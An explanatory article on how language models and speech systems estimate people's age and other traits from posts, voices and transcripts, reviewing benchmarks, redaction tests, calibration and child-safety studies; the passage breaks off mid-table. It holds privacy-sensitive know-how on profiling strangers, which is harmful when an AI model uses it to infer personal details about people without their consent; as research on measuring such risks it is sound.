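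The 49.6% could be too low for real users, because the invented users were told to hide their age, while many real people would mention theirs if a friendly stranger asked. It could also be too high, because the invented users were told to make their messages strongly reflect their profiles, which most people don't try to do in casual conversation. The 224 conversations were based on only 20 profiles, so a few talkative characters could also have changed the score a lot.

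### What redaction leaves behind

An obvious defence is to remove the revealing details. Staab and colleagues ran all the Reddit comments through a commercial text-analysis tool from Microsoft Azure, which masked anything it rated at least 40% likely to be a name, place, organisation, event, date, age, number or sum of money. It also masked words for types of people, such as "husband". They then gave GPT-4 the masked comments, told it that details were missing, and asked it to guess again.

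GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, though the tool had deleted every place name it found. Staab and colleagues report similar behaviour for age, income and place of birth. Redaction worked best on the details people had stated outright and worst on the ones a reader had to work out:

| How hard the trait was to work out | Accuracy before redaction | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
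| 1 (stated outright) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool looks for certain kinds of words, and a comment can reveal age without any of them. For example, a comment about revising for finals or waiting for a pension may contain no date, age or number for the tool to mask. Level 4 is the exception to the pattern because its clues were mostly things a reader would have to look up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool deletes those.

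The models' built-in safeguards offered little protection either. Meta's models refused none of the requests and Anthropic's refused 2.8%. Google's refused 10.7%, but many of those refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter.

### Synthetic Reddit users

Staab's team did not publish the Reddit profiles, because they contain real people's personal details. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthPAI, a set of comments by 300 fictional people, to give other researchers data to test on. *Beyond PII* (2025) calls SynthPAI the only public dataset for this task, and it has become a standard test.

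GPT-4 wrote the 300 profiles, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each profile gave values for all eight traits and described how such a person might write. LLMs then played these characters in 103 discussion threads, some on topics that tend to reveal a writer's age. They had to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the traits. In total, they wrote 7,823 comments, about 26 per profile. Forty people asked to tell the synthetic comments from real Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing.

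The ages in SynthPAI run from 19 to 75, with a median of 38. The set contains no minors, so a model's score on it is no evidence that the model can recognise a child.

Each character has a definite age, so readers' guesses don't have to stand in for the truth. But those guesses still affect which characters are in the age test. People read the comments with GPT-4's help and marked the traits that a reader could infer, and the researchers kept a label only where the reader's answer matched the character's profile. A 30-year-old character whose comments sound like a 50-year-old's therefore drops out of the test. Readers' answers matched the profiles 83% of the time across all traits, so this step removed a fair number of misleading cases.

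GPT-4's accuracy on SynthPAI was 76% overall and 69.4% on age, against 78.3% on age for the real profiles.

| Trait | Real Reddit profiles | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% |

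Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the generally lower scores to the fact that real people sometimes state their age or home town, which the characters could not do. The characters also gave the model less to read, since they post less than real Reddit users and write much shorter comments, according to *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025). However, using an LLM to write the posts raises scores. When it writes as a 60-year-old, it writes what it has learned to expect from 60-year-olds, and the LLM guessing the age has similar expectations. The ages of real 60-year-olds may be harder to guess.

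*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a baseline for SynthPAI. Always guessing the median age is within five years of the correct age for 24.0% of the 300 authors, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 11.30 years. GPT-4's 69.4% is much higher, though it covers only the authors whose age label passed the checks.

The same paper also estimated age from the running memory that some LLMs keep, a long list of numbers they update as they read. The researchers took 0.174% of those numbers from a Qwen model that had read an author's comments, and estimated the author's age with a predictor trained on other authors. The estimates had a mean absolute error of 6.56 years, and 47.7% were within five years of the true age. An attacker who obtained those numbers could estimate a writer's age without seeing the text.

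Age scores for newer chatbots on SynthPAI are harder to find than overall scores. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports overall accuracy across the eight traits of 70.6% for GPT-4o and 67.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reports age separately only for Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, which got 36.4% of ages right on synthetic comments. The overall scores don't show that newer models are worse than GPT-4 at inferring these traits, because researchers have used different subsets of SynthPAI and different rules for marking an answer correct.

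### Tests against self-reported ages

A better test would use real people whose ages come from somewhere other than their posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) came close by using Reddit users who displayed their age next to their username. GPT-4o scored 80.8% on age, though any range that contained the right age counted as correct. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) used Twitter accounts whose owners had reported their ages in a 2018 survey. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, only the usernames of 1,384 participants and let the models look up the accounts.

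The survey ages are good labels, but the age groups were too broad to test the models well. The models had to choose between 13 to 18, 19 to 24, 25 to 64, and 65 or over. The median age in the original survey was 33, so always answering "25 to 64" would probably have been right for most participants.

It is also unclear whether LLMs predict age better than models trained to do so. In a 2026 comparison, GPT-4o did worse than a trained classifier at predicting age bands, though GPT-4 beat the best entry in a 2018 contest at telling men from women by their tweets (90.2% against 82.2%, on slightly different data).

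### Three answers about happiness

The labelling rules for the Reddit profiles and SynthPAI tend to remove people whose writing suggests the wrong age, whereas Lee looked for such people. The three exam answers came from a biology class at an American community college, and the writers, aged 17, 28 and 45, recorded their own ages.

The 17-year-old's answer is 56 words long and begins, "Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations depending on the person." At the end, the writer is content with life but unsure about being happy. The answer doesn't mention a job, a school, a date or a possession, so a reader can judge the writer's age only from the style. The 28-year-old describes a warm feeling of being at home and lists a roof, food, clothes, a car and a phone. The 45-year-old wants season tickets to the Vegas Golden Knights, an ice hockey team, and incorrectly writes "whom" instead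 of "who".

In the matching test, each model had to use each of the three labels (an age and a sex) once. Of the six ways to do this, one gets all three right, three get exactly one right, and two get none, so random guessing averages one correct label out of three. In a separate test without labels, the models had to guess an age for each answer. Lee scored only the guesses for the 17-year-old's answer, and counted a guess as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

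| Model | Labels matched correctly | Average stated confidence when matching | Age of the 17-year-old right without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 33% | – | – |

The three weakest models repeatedly mistook the 17-year-old for an older writer. In 126 attempts, they attributed the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old 72 times, to the 45-year-old 34 times, and to the correct writer 20 times. Their stated reasons included emotional maturity and stage of life, so they had taken formal, hedged sentences as a sign of age. They therefore had to give the youngest label to someone else. After Lee revealed the true ages, DeepSeek V4 explained that it had treated enthusiasm for sport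 and a grammatical slip as adolescent.

Register is linguists' term for the variety of language that suits a situation. A model that confuses register with age will misjudge people's ages when they write for an unusual audience.

Lee added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the models that writers may adapt their style to their readers. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 63% to 84%, and Claude Fable 5 got all 72 labels right, but the three weakest models did not improve. Accurate background information could lower scores. When the prompt included the fact that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 94% to 69%. Perhaps it treated 17-year-olds as unlikely college students. Lee suspects that the model mistook a fact about the setting for a fact about the people, but did not test this.

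When a model is given the three ages, it only has to put the writers in order, and once it has confidently placed one, only two arrangements remain for the others. A model that estimates the writers' ages as 24, 33 and 50 can match all three correctly even if its estimate for the youngest is seven years off. Outside a test, a model isn't given a list of possible ages, so the scores without labels are the better guide to everyday use.

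Dozens of repeated trials on the same three people show how consistent each model is, but three people are too few to rank the models, and another three might reverse the order. The study also has no human comparison. The paid workers who read 20 tweets per person were off by more than seven years on average, so a person shown these 56 words might not get within three years of 17 either. The signed originals have also gone missing, so nobody else can check the ages against them.

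### Confidence that tells you little

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. DeepSeek V4 was overconfident, averaging 88% confidence and 23% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 67% confidence and 94% accuracy.

Lee also checked whether each model was more confident when it was right. Only Claude Fable 5 was, and only slightly (a correlation of 0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable link, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. With only three texts, these correlations may partly reflect which texts each model happened to get wrong. If they hold more widely, a company that checked only the low-confidence guesses by hand would be checking the wrong ones.

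A model's explanation of its mistake is also a poor guide to its accuracy. After Lee revealed the answers, DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy of the six. Each session started afresh, so the model could not improve from one to the next. A reader who saw only its explanations would have greatly overestimated its judgement.

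GPT-5.6 Sol refused to assign any labels in 15 of its sessions, and in some of those it responded that nobody can reliably infer age or sex from an anonymous piece of writing. GPT-4o, the same company's model from two years earlier, never refused.

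## How do models estimate age from the sound of a voice?

The sound of a voice holds evidence of the speaker's age, whatever the words, because the parts of the body that produce it change as they grow and wear out. Most listeners could tell whether a person reading out a phone number was eight or eighty.

### What age does to a voice

Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds, two small bands of tissue in the larynx, vibrate. The rate of vibration, measured in hertz (Hz), or vibrations per second, sets the pitch. The sound then passes through the vocal tract, the space between the folds and the lips, which strengthens some frequencies, called formants, and weakens others. A shorter tract has higher formants, so a small child sounds small as well as high-pitched. *Adults’ Perception of Children’s Vowel Production* gives the tract's length as about 6 to 8 cm at birth and 15 to 18 cm in adulthood.

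The voice changes most at puberty. According to *The interference of voice change on structural vocal cords lesions*, boys' voices drop by an octave, to half their original frequency, between 13 and 15, and girls' voices drop by three or four semitones between 12 and 14. The vocal folds lengthen much more in boys, and *Effect of sex hormones on human voice physiology* reports adult lengths of about 1.6 cm in men and 1.0 cm in women.

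The table below shows typical pitch by age. The childhood figures come from 310 children in *Normative study of vocal acoustic parameters from children*, and the figures for 16-year-olds come from *Genetics and voice production in childhood and adolescence*. The adult figures come from recordings of 12,901 Icelanders aged 18 to 93 in *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans* (Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues, 2023). Languages and speaking tasks differed between the sources, so small gaps between rows mean little.

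| Age | Male pitch | Female pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 269 Hz | 261 Hz |
| 12 | 234 Hz | 239 Hz |
| 16 | 130 Hz | 220–225 Hz |
| 20s | 124 Hz | 223 Hz |
| 60 | 124 Hz | 197 Hz |
| 90 | 137 Hz | about the same as at 60 |

The average boy's pitch falls by about 104 Hz between the ages of 12 and 16, and the average man's stays level from his twenties to 60. Older minors are hard to tell from young adults because, by 16, a boy's average pitch is within 6 Hz of a man's, and a girl's is about the same as that of a woman in her twenties. A model that has to separate 16-year-olds from 19-year-olds therefore needs clues other than pitch.

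The voice shows age least clearly in middle adulthood, because people of the same age differ far more than one person changes in ten years. A woman's pitch falls by about 0.8 Hz a year until she is 60, or 8 Hz in a decade. In *Vocal Age Disguise*, which measured 18 women and 18 men, the standard deviation of pitch among women aged 20 to 25 was 20 Hz. Genes account for some of the variation between people. Gisladottir and colleagues found a common variant that raises pitch by about 2.1 Hz per copy, so a woman with two copies has the pitch of a woman without it who is about five years younger.

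Speaking rate follows a similar course. The women in *Vocal Age Disguise* spoke 4.2 syllables a second in their early twenties, 4.1 in their early forties and 3.5 in their early sixties. The voice also becomes less steady later in life. *The Perception of Operational Sex Ratios by Voice* lists slower speech, poorer breath control, more noise from the larynx, and higher jitter and shimmer (small irregularities in the timing and loudness of successive vibrations) among the changes with age. *Machine-Learning Analysis of Voice Samples Recorded through Smartphones* attributes such changes partly to vocal folds that lose elasticity and glands that produce less moisture.

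Human listeners judge age well from these signs. *The Perception of Operational Sex Ratios by Voice* cites a meta-analysis in which listeners' guesses correlated at 0.85 with speakers' real ages. But listeners tend to guess too high for young voices and too low for old ones, as players of the Dutch guessing game did with tweets.

### From a recording to an estimate

A computer receives a recording as a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. It cuts the list into frames of a few hundredths of a second, short enough that the sound barely changes within each one. Older systems then summarise how each frame's energy is spread across low and high frequencies in a few dozen numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), using a frequency scale that roughly matches human hearing.

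Newer systems use a large speech network, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, to turn each frame of audio into an embedding. Both networks train on thousands of hours of speech with stretches of the audio hidden and no labels for age or anything else. Wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the missing piece from several candidates, while WavLM learns to predict it. WavLM's training sometimes overlays unrelated audio, so it also has to keep different sources apart.

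Some signs of age end up in the embeddings anyway. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, looked for the directions in which WavLM's embeddings vary most between recordings. Variation along the leading direction was related to pitch, sex and jitter, and variation along the next was related to loudness and speaking rate. By changing the embeddings along the pitch direction and converting them back into sound, they could move a voice's average pitch anywhere between 100 and 300 Hz.

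The model then pools the frames, usually by averaging them:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) ÷ T

Here h₁ to h_T are the embeddings of the T frames and e is the embedding of the whole recording. Averaging cancels much of what changes from frame to frame, such as the vowel in a particular word, and keeps what stays the same, mostly characteristics of the speaker's voice. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) found that the average of 50 frames, or one second of audio, revealed traits such as age far better than any single frame they tried.

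The last step turns e into an age. It can be a weighted sum, like the Facebook lexicon but with embedding numbers in place of word shares, or a small neural network. *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers* (Burkhardt, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) used a small network on top of wav2vec 2.0. A three-second clip gives this system about 150 frames of 1,024 numbers each. The system averages the frames into one list of 1,024 numbers and outputs a value between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 100 years, so 0.37 means 37. A second output classifies the speaker as child, female or male. Processing the clip took 0.034 seconds on one graphics card, so the card could process nearly 90 hours of speech in an hour.

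Estimating age doesn't require all of the network's layers. Burkhardt and colleagues kept only six of wav2vec 2.0's 24 main layers and lost very little accuracy. Herron and colleagues found that when they trained speech networks further to transcribe words, the later layers lost much of their information about age and sex, probably because a transcript is the same whoever speaks it.

### Separate rules for separate regions

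With a weighted sum, a given change in the embedding always means the same number of years, but voices don't change steadily with age. Women's pitch falls until about 60 and then levels off, so a rule that is right for 40-year-olds will be wrong for 75-year-olds. A large neural network can learn these uneven changes, but it needs many recordings with reliable ages, which are scarce.

Alharthi, Zamani and colleagues (2025), in *Tessellated Linear Model for Age Prediction from Voice*, propose a compromise. Their Tessellated Linear Model (TLM) divides the space of possible embeddings into regions and fits a separate weighted sum in each. For a recording whose embedding e falls in region n, the estimate is

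estimated age = bₙ + rₙ · e

where bₙ is the region's constant, rₙ is its list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each number in e by its weight and adding up the results.

To find the regions, the program starts with all the training recordings. It tries an age threshold, say 30, and trains a simple classifier to tell from the embedding whether a speaker is above or below it. The classifier divides the recordings into two groups, and the program fits a separate weighted sum to each. It does the same for other thresholds and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. It then repeats the process within each group until further splits stop helping. The final model has ten regions.

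The speaker's age is unknown at test time, so the classifiers choose the region. In hard routing, the simplest version, each classifier sends the recording left or right until it reaches a final region. In soft routing, the model combines the estimates made on the way down, weighted by the classifiers' confidence. Alharthi and colleagues also tried adjusting the embeddings after building the regions.

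All the tests used TIMIT, a collection of short sentences read aloud by Americans. The speakers were 20 to 58 years old, and the test set had 1,680 recordings.

| Method | MAE on TIMIT (years) |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean age | 5.55 |
| Attention network from 2021 | 5.03 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 4.85 |
| Small neural network | 4.73 |
| One weighted sum for everybody | 4.49 |
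| wav2vec 2.0 with separate male and female encoders, 2022 | 4.13 |
| TLM, hard routing | 4.09 |
| TLM, soft routing | 4.02 |
| TLM, adjusted embeddings | 3.97 |

The best TLM version has a mean absolute error (MAE) 28% below the baseline. Two older methods in the same comparison did worse than always guessing the mean, with errors of 5.83 and 7.19 years. The Facebook lexicon beat its own baseline by 40 to 45%, but the two gains are only roughly comparable because the Facebook users included teenagers, whose ages are easier to estimate.

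Alharthi and colleagues' model has an error 0.16 years, or about two months, lower than the 2022 model's. They describe the improvement over earlier work as significant, but TIMIT's test set contains only 168 people, and a different 168 might reverse the ranking. The comparison with a single weighted sum on the same kind of embedding is more informative. Dividing the space into regions and adjusting the embeddings together reduced the error by about half a year.

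The paper also reports that the error falls to 0.49 years if the program uses the speaker's true age to choose the region. This is weak evidence of what better classifiers could achieve. Each region covers a limited range of ages, so choosing the right one already provides most of the answer.

The model in *Estimation of speaker age and height from speech signal* (2022) had a root mean squared error of 5.54 years for men and 6.49 for women. This measure counts large misses more heavily than the MAE does. The model may have done worse on women because TIMIT's training set has more than twice as many recordings of men. Women's pitch changes more than men's between 20 and 60, which might otherwise make their ages easier to estimate.

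### Training on more speakers

TIMIT is small and its speakers are mostly young adults. Burkhardt and colleagues trained on four datasets, including TIMIT, VoxCeleb2 (YouTube interviews and other clips of well-known people) and aGender, a collection of German telephone speech that was the only one with many children. The MAE ranged from 7.1 to 10.8 years depending on the dataset. These errors are much larger than TLM's, but the tests were harder. For TIMIT, they chose test speakers evenly across decades of age and left out many people in their twenties, which also makes guessing the same age for everyone less accurate.

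The wav2vec 2.0 system outperformed the winner of a 2010 contest, which used hand-designed acoustic features, at sorting aGender speakers into children, youths, adults and seniors. Averaged over the four groups, it identified 61% of speakers correctly, compared with 52% for the older system and 25% expected from random guessing. That is a gain of nine percentage points over thirteen years, a period that included the arrival of large speech networks.

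Yang, Thebaud and Dehak (2025), in *Demographic Attributes Prediction from Speech Using WavLM Embeddings*, put small networks on top of WavLM and reported an MAE of 4.94 years on TIMIT, 5.21 on recordings of people reading the same English paragraph, and about 5.5 on VoxCeleb2. The TIMIT error is 11% lower than TLM's constant-guess baseline on a test set of the same size. They compare it with three MFCC-based networks whose errors, between 5.53 and 6.16 years, are no better than a constant guess.

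Their largest gain was on VoxCeleb2, where earlier systems' estimates had been off by more than nine years. But Yang and colleagues tested on 84 speakers, while Burkhardt and colleagues, who used the data split from that earlier work, tested on 1,105. Some of the gain may therefore come from testing on different speakers.

Vox-Profile, a 2025 benchmark, is a loose successor to Burkhardt's system. It uses more than 15 public datasets to test how well speech models recognise age, sex, accent, emotion and other traits in English speech. The reported score for sorting speakers into three broad age groups was 69.5%, but how good that is depends on the share of speakers in the largest group. Some large language models now accept audio, and tests on *AudioPrivacy*, a dataset of 1,000 Chinese speakers, found that such models can also profile speakers.

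### Children's voices

Children's voices change quickly, which might make their ages easy to estimate, and some scores are very high. *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings from four versions of wav2vec 2.0, all trained on adult speech, to classify children by exact year of age. Accuracy was 97.14% on CMU Kids, a set of speech from American children aged 6 to 11, and 86.05% on a British set covering ages 4 to 14. Embeddings from the network's early layers worked best. The same classifier scored 89.97% and 80.92% when it used MFCCs instead.

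The 97% figure is hard to reconcile with how children's voices develop. Between ages 6 and 12, pitch falls by about 6 Hz a year in boys and 4 Hz in girls, and it varies among children of the same age. Other signs of age, such as formants and pronunciation, also change, but it would still be surprising if a model could tell an eight-year-old from a nine-year-old almost every time.

Sinha and colleagues' classifier may have recognised individual children instead of estimating their ages. The CMU Kids dataset has 76 speakers with about 68 recordings each. Sinha and colleagues used 70% of the material for training and 30% for testing, but do not mention keeping each child's recordings on one side of that split. Without that precaution, a classifier can score well by recognising voices, just as one trained on posts can by recognising writers.

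Herron and colleagues found that their simple classifiers scored far better on the speakers they had trained on than on new ones, because they were memorising which person belonged to which group. The same embeddings identified individuals almost perfectly among about 1,000 speakers but were far less accurate on age groups. To prevent this memorisation, the team added a component that penalised the classifier when its middle step held information about who was speaking.

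The British result has a different weakness. Its 86% accuracy comes from a test of only 129 recordings, 111 of which the model classified correctly. Sinha and colleagues also tried many layers and embedding sizes and reported the best result, which tends to inflate accuracy on a test set this small.

### New recordings

People who use an age model will rarely record themselves in the same way as the people in its training data. Burkhardt and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by training a version of their system on aGender alone and testing it on the other datasets. Compared with the version trained on all the datasets, its MAE was about one year higher on Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences, and four to five years higher on TIMIT and VoxCeleb2. The system generally underestimated speakers' ages.

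Several things changed at once in that test. The telephone lines used for aGender carry no sound above 4,000 Hz, so the system never learned from higher frequencies. The language changed too. Formants depend on the vowels people say, and languages use different vowels in different proportions, so the average formants in a recording shift even if the speakers are the same age. Pitch also distinguishes words in languages such as Mandarin. A model that links slow speech with age may overestimate the age of people who speak slowly because they are using a second language.

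*Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (Chou, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher test of Burkhardt's system and Vox-Profile's WavLM age model, applying both unchanged to recordings of people speaking inside MRI scanners, which are extremely loud. The recordings had already gone through noise cancellation, and the researchers also tried three further clean-up programs. The main group had 73 adults with known ages, from a collection of people aged 18 to 59.

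| Version of the recordings | MAE, Burkhardt's system | MAE, Vox-Profile's model |
|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 7.28 | 9.00 |
| Cleaned with Denoiser | 5.58 | 7.22 |
| Cleaned with PASE | 8.24 | 7.00 |
| Cleaned with RE-USE | 6.46 | 6.27 |

Changing only the program used to clean up the audio raised the error of Burkhardt's system from 5.58 to 8.24 years on the same recordings. Cleaner-sounding audio did not always improve the estimates, since PASE helped one model and hurt the other. The embeddings partly explain this. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues found that one of the main directions in WavLM's embeddings follows loudness and others follow noise, both of which depend partly on the microphone and the room. A model that has learned to treat noise from the larynx as a sign of age can therefore overestimate a speaker's age in a noisy room.

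Chou and colleagues also tested 14 people, 11 of them children aged six to eight. Vox-Profile's model overestimated their ages by 17 to 23 years on average, which would put a typical seven-year-old at 25 or more. An error that large would make the model useless for spotting young children on a voice-chat service. Its youngest training speakers were teenagers, whereas Burkhardt's system was trained on aGender, which includes children. Chou and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain the difference, but the two systems also differ in other ways, and 14 people is a very small sample.

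Age is harder to estimate from short clips. The differences between vowels and consonants mostly average out over half a minute but not over one second, so a speaker who says "ee" twice in a one-second clip will have different average formants from one who says "oh". Having more recordings of a person helps. Burkhardt's system reached an agreement score of 0.39 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) on the MRI adults when Chou and colleagues scored every recording separately, and 0.49 when they averaged each person's estimates first. Some of that rise may come from giving each speaker equal weight.

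Emotional speech also makes age harder to estimate. Burkhardt's system had an MAE of 8.35 years on a set of recordings of acted emotions, but 5.94 years on just the neutral recordings in that set. The team attributes the difference to a lack of emotional speech in its training data.

Speakers can also change their apparent age on purpose. In *Vocal Age Disguise*, women in their early sixties who tried to sound younger raised their average pitch from 191 to 200 Hz and their speaking rate from 3.5 to 4.1 syllables a second. Both figures almost match those of the study's women in their early twenties speaking naturally. Voice anonymisation software can alter a voice without the speaker having to act.

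### Voices that don't match their age

Some people's voices are consistently unusual for their age. *Flexible voices* notes that general health, smoking and occupation affect how fast a voice ages, and that teachers often report chronic vocal fatigue and voice loss. *Presbylarynx Revisited*, a 2026 review of the ageing larynx, adds that acoustic measurements overlap between older people with and without symptoms, and between ageing and other voice disorders. A 35-year-old with damaged vocal folds can have the roughness typical of an 80-year-old's voice.

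A model will probably guess too old for a hoarse 35-year-old, and it can't detect that this estimate is less reliable. More training data won't fully solve this, because two people of different ages can sound alike. Burkhardt and colleagues report errors by dataset, not by health or smoking, so an average error of seven years could include a twenty-year error for a teacher who has spent ten years shouting over a classroom.

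## Does a transcript reveal less about age than the recording?

A transcript leaves out the speaker's pitch, hoarseness and speaking rate, but it keeps the words, which reveal age in speech much as they do in posts. If a caller mentions her mortgage and her daughter's exams, someone reading the transcript gets the same two clues to her age as someone listening to the call.

A transcript can contain a lot of information about age. In 2011, Nguyen, Smith and Rosé tested a model on telephone calls using only the transcripts, and its average error was smaller than any that Burkhardt's team reported for their voice system 12 years later. The two studies had different speakers, so the comparison doesn't show that words are a better guide to age than voices.

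Tang (2025), in *Aged to Perfection*, found something similar in transcripts of everyday British conversation, with speakers aged 2 to 91. A simple classifier sorted speakers by their words into five age groups (0–12, 13–19, 20–35, 36–55, and 56 or over) and was right 73% of the time. Always guessing the most common group would have been right about 40% of the time. Children talked about "mummy" and chocolate, adults under 56 about email and business, and the oldest group about church, television and hospital. Using only hesitations and conversational fillers, up to 62% of speakers could be placed correctly, though a transcript includes those only if the transcriber writes them down. Most mistakes were between neighbouring groups. The test was small, with about 106 speakers judging by the published scores, and including toddlers must have made it easier.

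### Pairs of podcast speakers

Both models learned from transcripts of people whose ages were on record. Tsaprazlis and colleagues studied what systems could infer from a transcript without that training. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains transcripts of 12,509 speakers from two podcast collections. They removed passages with noise or background music, ran two speech-recognition programs on the rest, and kept only the passages where the two transcripts almost matched.

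Each trial paired about 200 words from one transcript with up to 20 utterances from another. In some trials, the system had to judge whether the two came from the same speaker. In others, it had to judge whether they came from two people of the same sex, accent group (North American or other) or age group (under 30, 30 to 60, over 60). The researchers tested three large language models (LLMs), which answered with a number from 0 to 100, and five older programs that measure how similar two texts are, including SentenceBERT, which compares their meanings. The table shows equal error rates (EERs), where 0.5 is chance, for pairs from different episodes in one of the collections.

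| Do the two transcripts share a… | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0.285 | 0.281 | 0.351 |
| Accent group | 0.268 | 0.320 | 0.494 |
| Sex | 0.377 | 0.420 | 0.484 |
| Age group | 0.459 | 0.481 | 0.469 |

The two LLMs in the table were clearly better than chance at recognising a speaker. This extends earlier work on linking transcripts to people. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (2023) applied programs designed to identify writers to hand-transcribed conversations, and *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) did the same with more error-prone transcripts from speech-recognition software.

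Some of the LLMs' success at recognising speakers probably came from the subject of the podcast. In the second collection, 81% of the same-speaker pairs came from two episodes of one series, while every different-speaker pair came from two different series. A host who talks about beekeeping every week is easy to match to another beekeeping episode. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues used only pairs from different series, GPT-5-mini's EER rose from 0.253 to 0.402 and Llama's from 0.262 to 0.391. That is still better than chance, but far less alarming for somebody who appears on two unrelated shows. (Releasing shorter transcripts weakened the link in the main tests, though not in this stricter one.)

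Age was the hardest trait to match. One of the older programs, which compares writing style, had the lowest EERs, at 0.447 for pairs from different episodes and 0.440 for pairs from the same episode. Llama did worse than chance on the pooled trials, with an EER of 0.546, and improved when it had less text. Tsaprazlis and colleagues attribute this to bias in how it answered. They conclude that there is no reliable evidence that these systems can tell from transcripts whether two people are in the same age group.

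### How wrong labels hide a real signal

That conclusion depends on the age labels, which came from Burkhardt's voice system for one collection and Vox-Profile's for the other. The labels matched the judgement of most listeners only 64% of the time, and the listeners agreed with one another 60 to 76% of the time.

Errors in such labels could give even a perfect reader, who can tell everybody's true age group from a transcript, an EER of about 0.42. This rough calculation assumes that the three age groups are equally common, that 64% of the labels are right, and that the wrong ones are split evenly between the other two groups. Because one or both labels in a pair are often wrong, the reader would answer "same" for only 47% of the pairs labelled "same", but also for 26% of those labelled "different".

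The table extends the calculation to a text model that places 70% of speakers in the right group.

| Speakers the text model places correctly | Age labels that are right | EER on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.38 |
| 100% | 64% | 0.42 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.48 |

The best measured EER of 0.44 could therefore reflect either a poor text model or poor labels. The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers averaged the voice models' outputs over all of a speaker's recordings, which should make a label more reliable than one based on a single clip. The listeners may also have been wrong where the voice model was right. To settle this, researchers would need to run the same test on speakers of known age.

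### "Same age group?" and "How old?"

Even with perfect labels, judging whether two people are in the same age group is a different task from estimating one person's age, because a mistake about either person can make the answer wrong. A text model that places 70% of speakers in the correct age group looks useful for estimating one person's age, but its equal error rate on pairs is 0.38.

The boundaries between age groups also cause problems. The benchmark counts speakers aged 31 and 59 as a match, but not speakers aged 29 and 31. A model that estimated the second pair's ages as 30 and 30 would be off by one year for each speaker and still get the pair wrong. In one of the two collections, 76% of the speakers were in the 30–60 group, so about 95% of the matching pairs in a random draw would be two people from that group, who may be nearly 30 years apart.

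The models in the pair test also had less information. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé trained their model on callers with recorded ages, and Tang used everything each person had said. The LLMs in the podcast test were given no examples and saw only a sample of each speaker's words.

So a transcript may contain substantial information about age even if a model scores near chance on pairs, and a model that does well on single speakers may still be unable to match two strangers by age. Tests in which a model estimates a speaker's age are better evidence of what a transcript reveals about one person's age, especially if they use both the transcript and the recording.

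### The same children as audio and as text

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how well LLMs that accept audio infer speakers' traits from recordings and from transcripts. It used more than 22,000 clips, mostly from public lectures, and took the speakers' details from biographies and other records. Across eight traits, including age, the models did better than random guessing with the audio but worse than random guessing with only a transcript. One possible reason for the low transcript score is that the benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, and a model may decline to guess from a few lines of a lecture. Even with the audio, the models were unreliable on age. The best of the 13 was right 50% of the time, and GPT-4o's audio version, which refused about a quarter of the requests, was right 2.6% of the time.

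Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested age more directly in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*. They took classroom recordings of 250 American children aged about 8 to 11 and gave either the audio or a word-for-word transcript to three LLMs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. They asked each model three questions, three times each: was the speaker over 13, was the speaker over 18, and how old was the speaker? Every speaker was under 13, so every "yes" was a mistake.

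| Clip length and model | Judged over 13 from audio | Judged over 13 from transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, Gemini | 11.6% | 51.7% |
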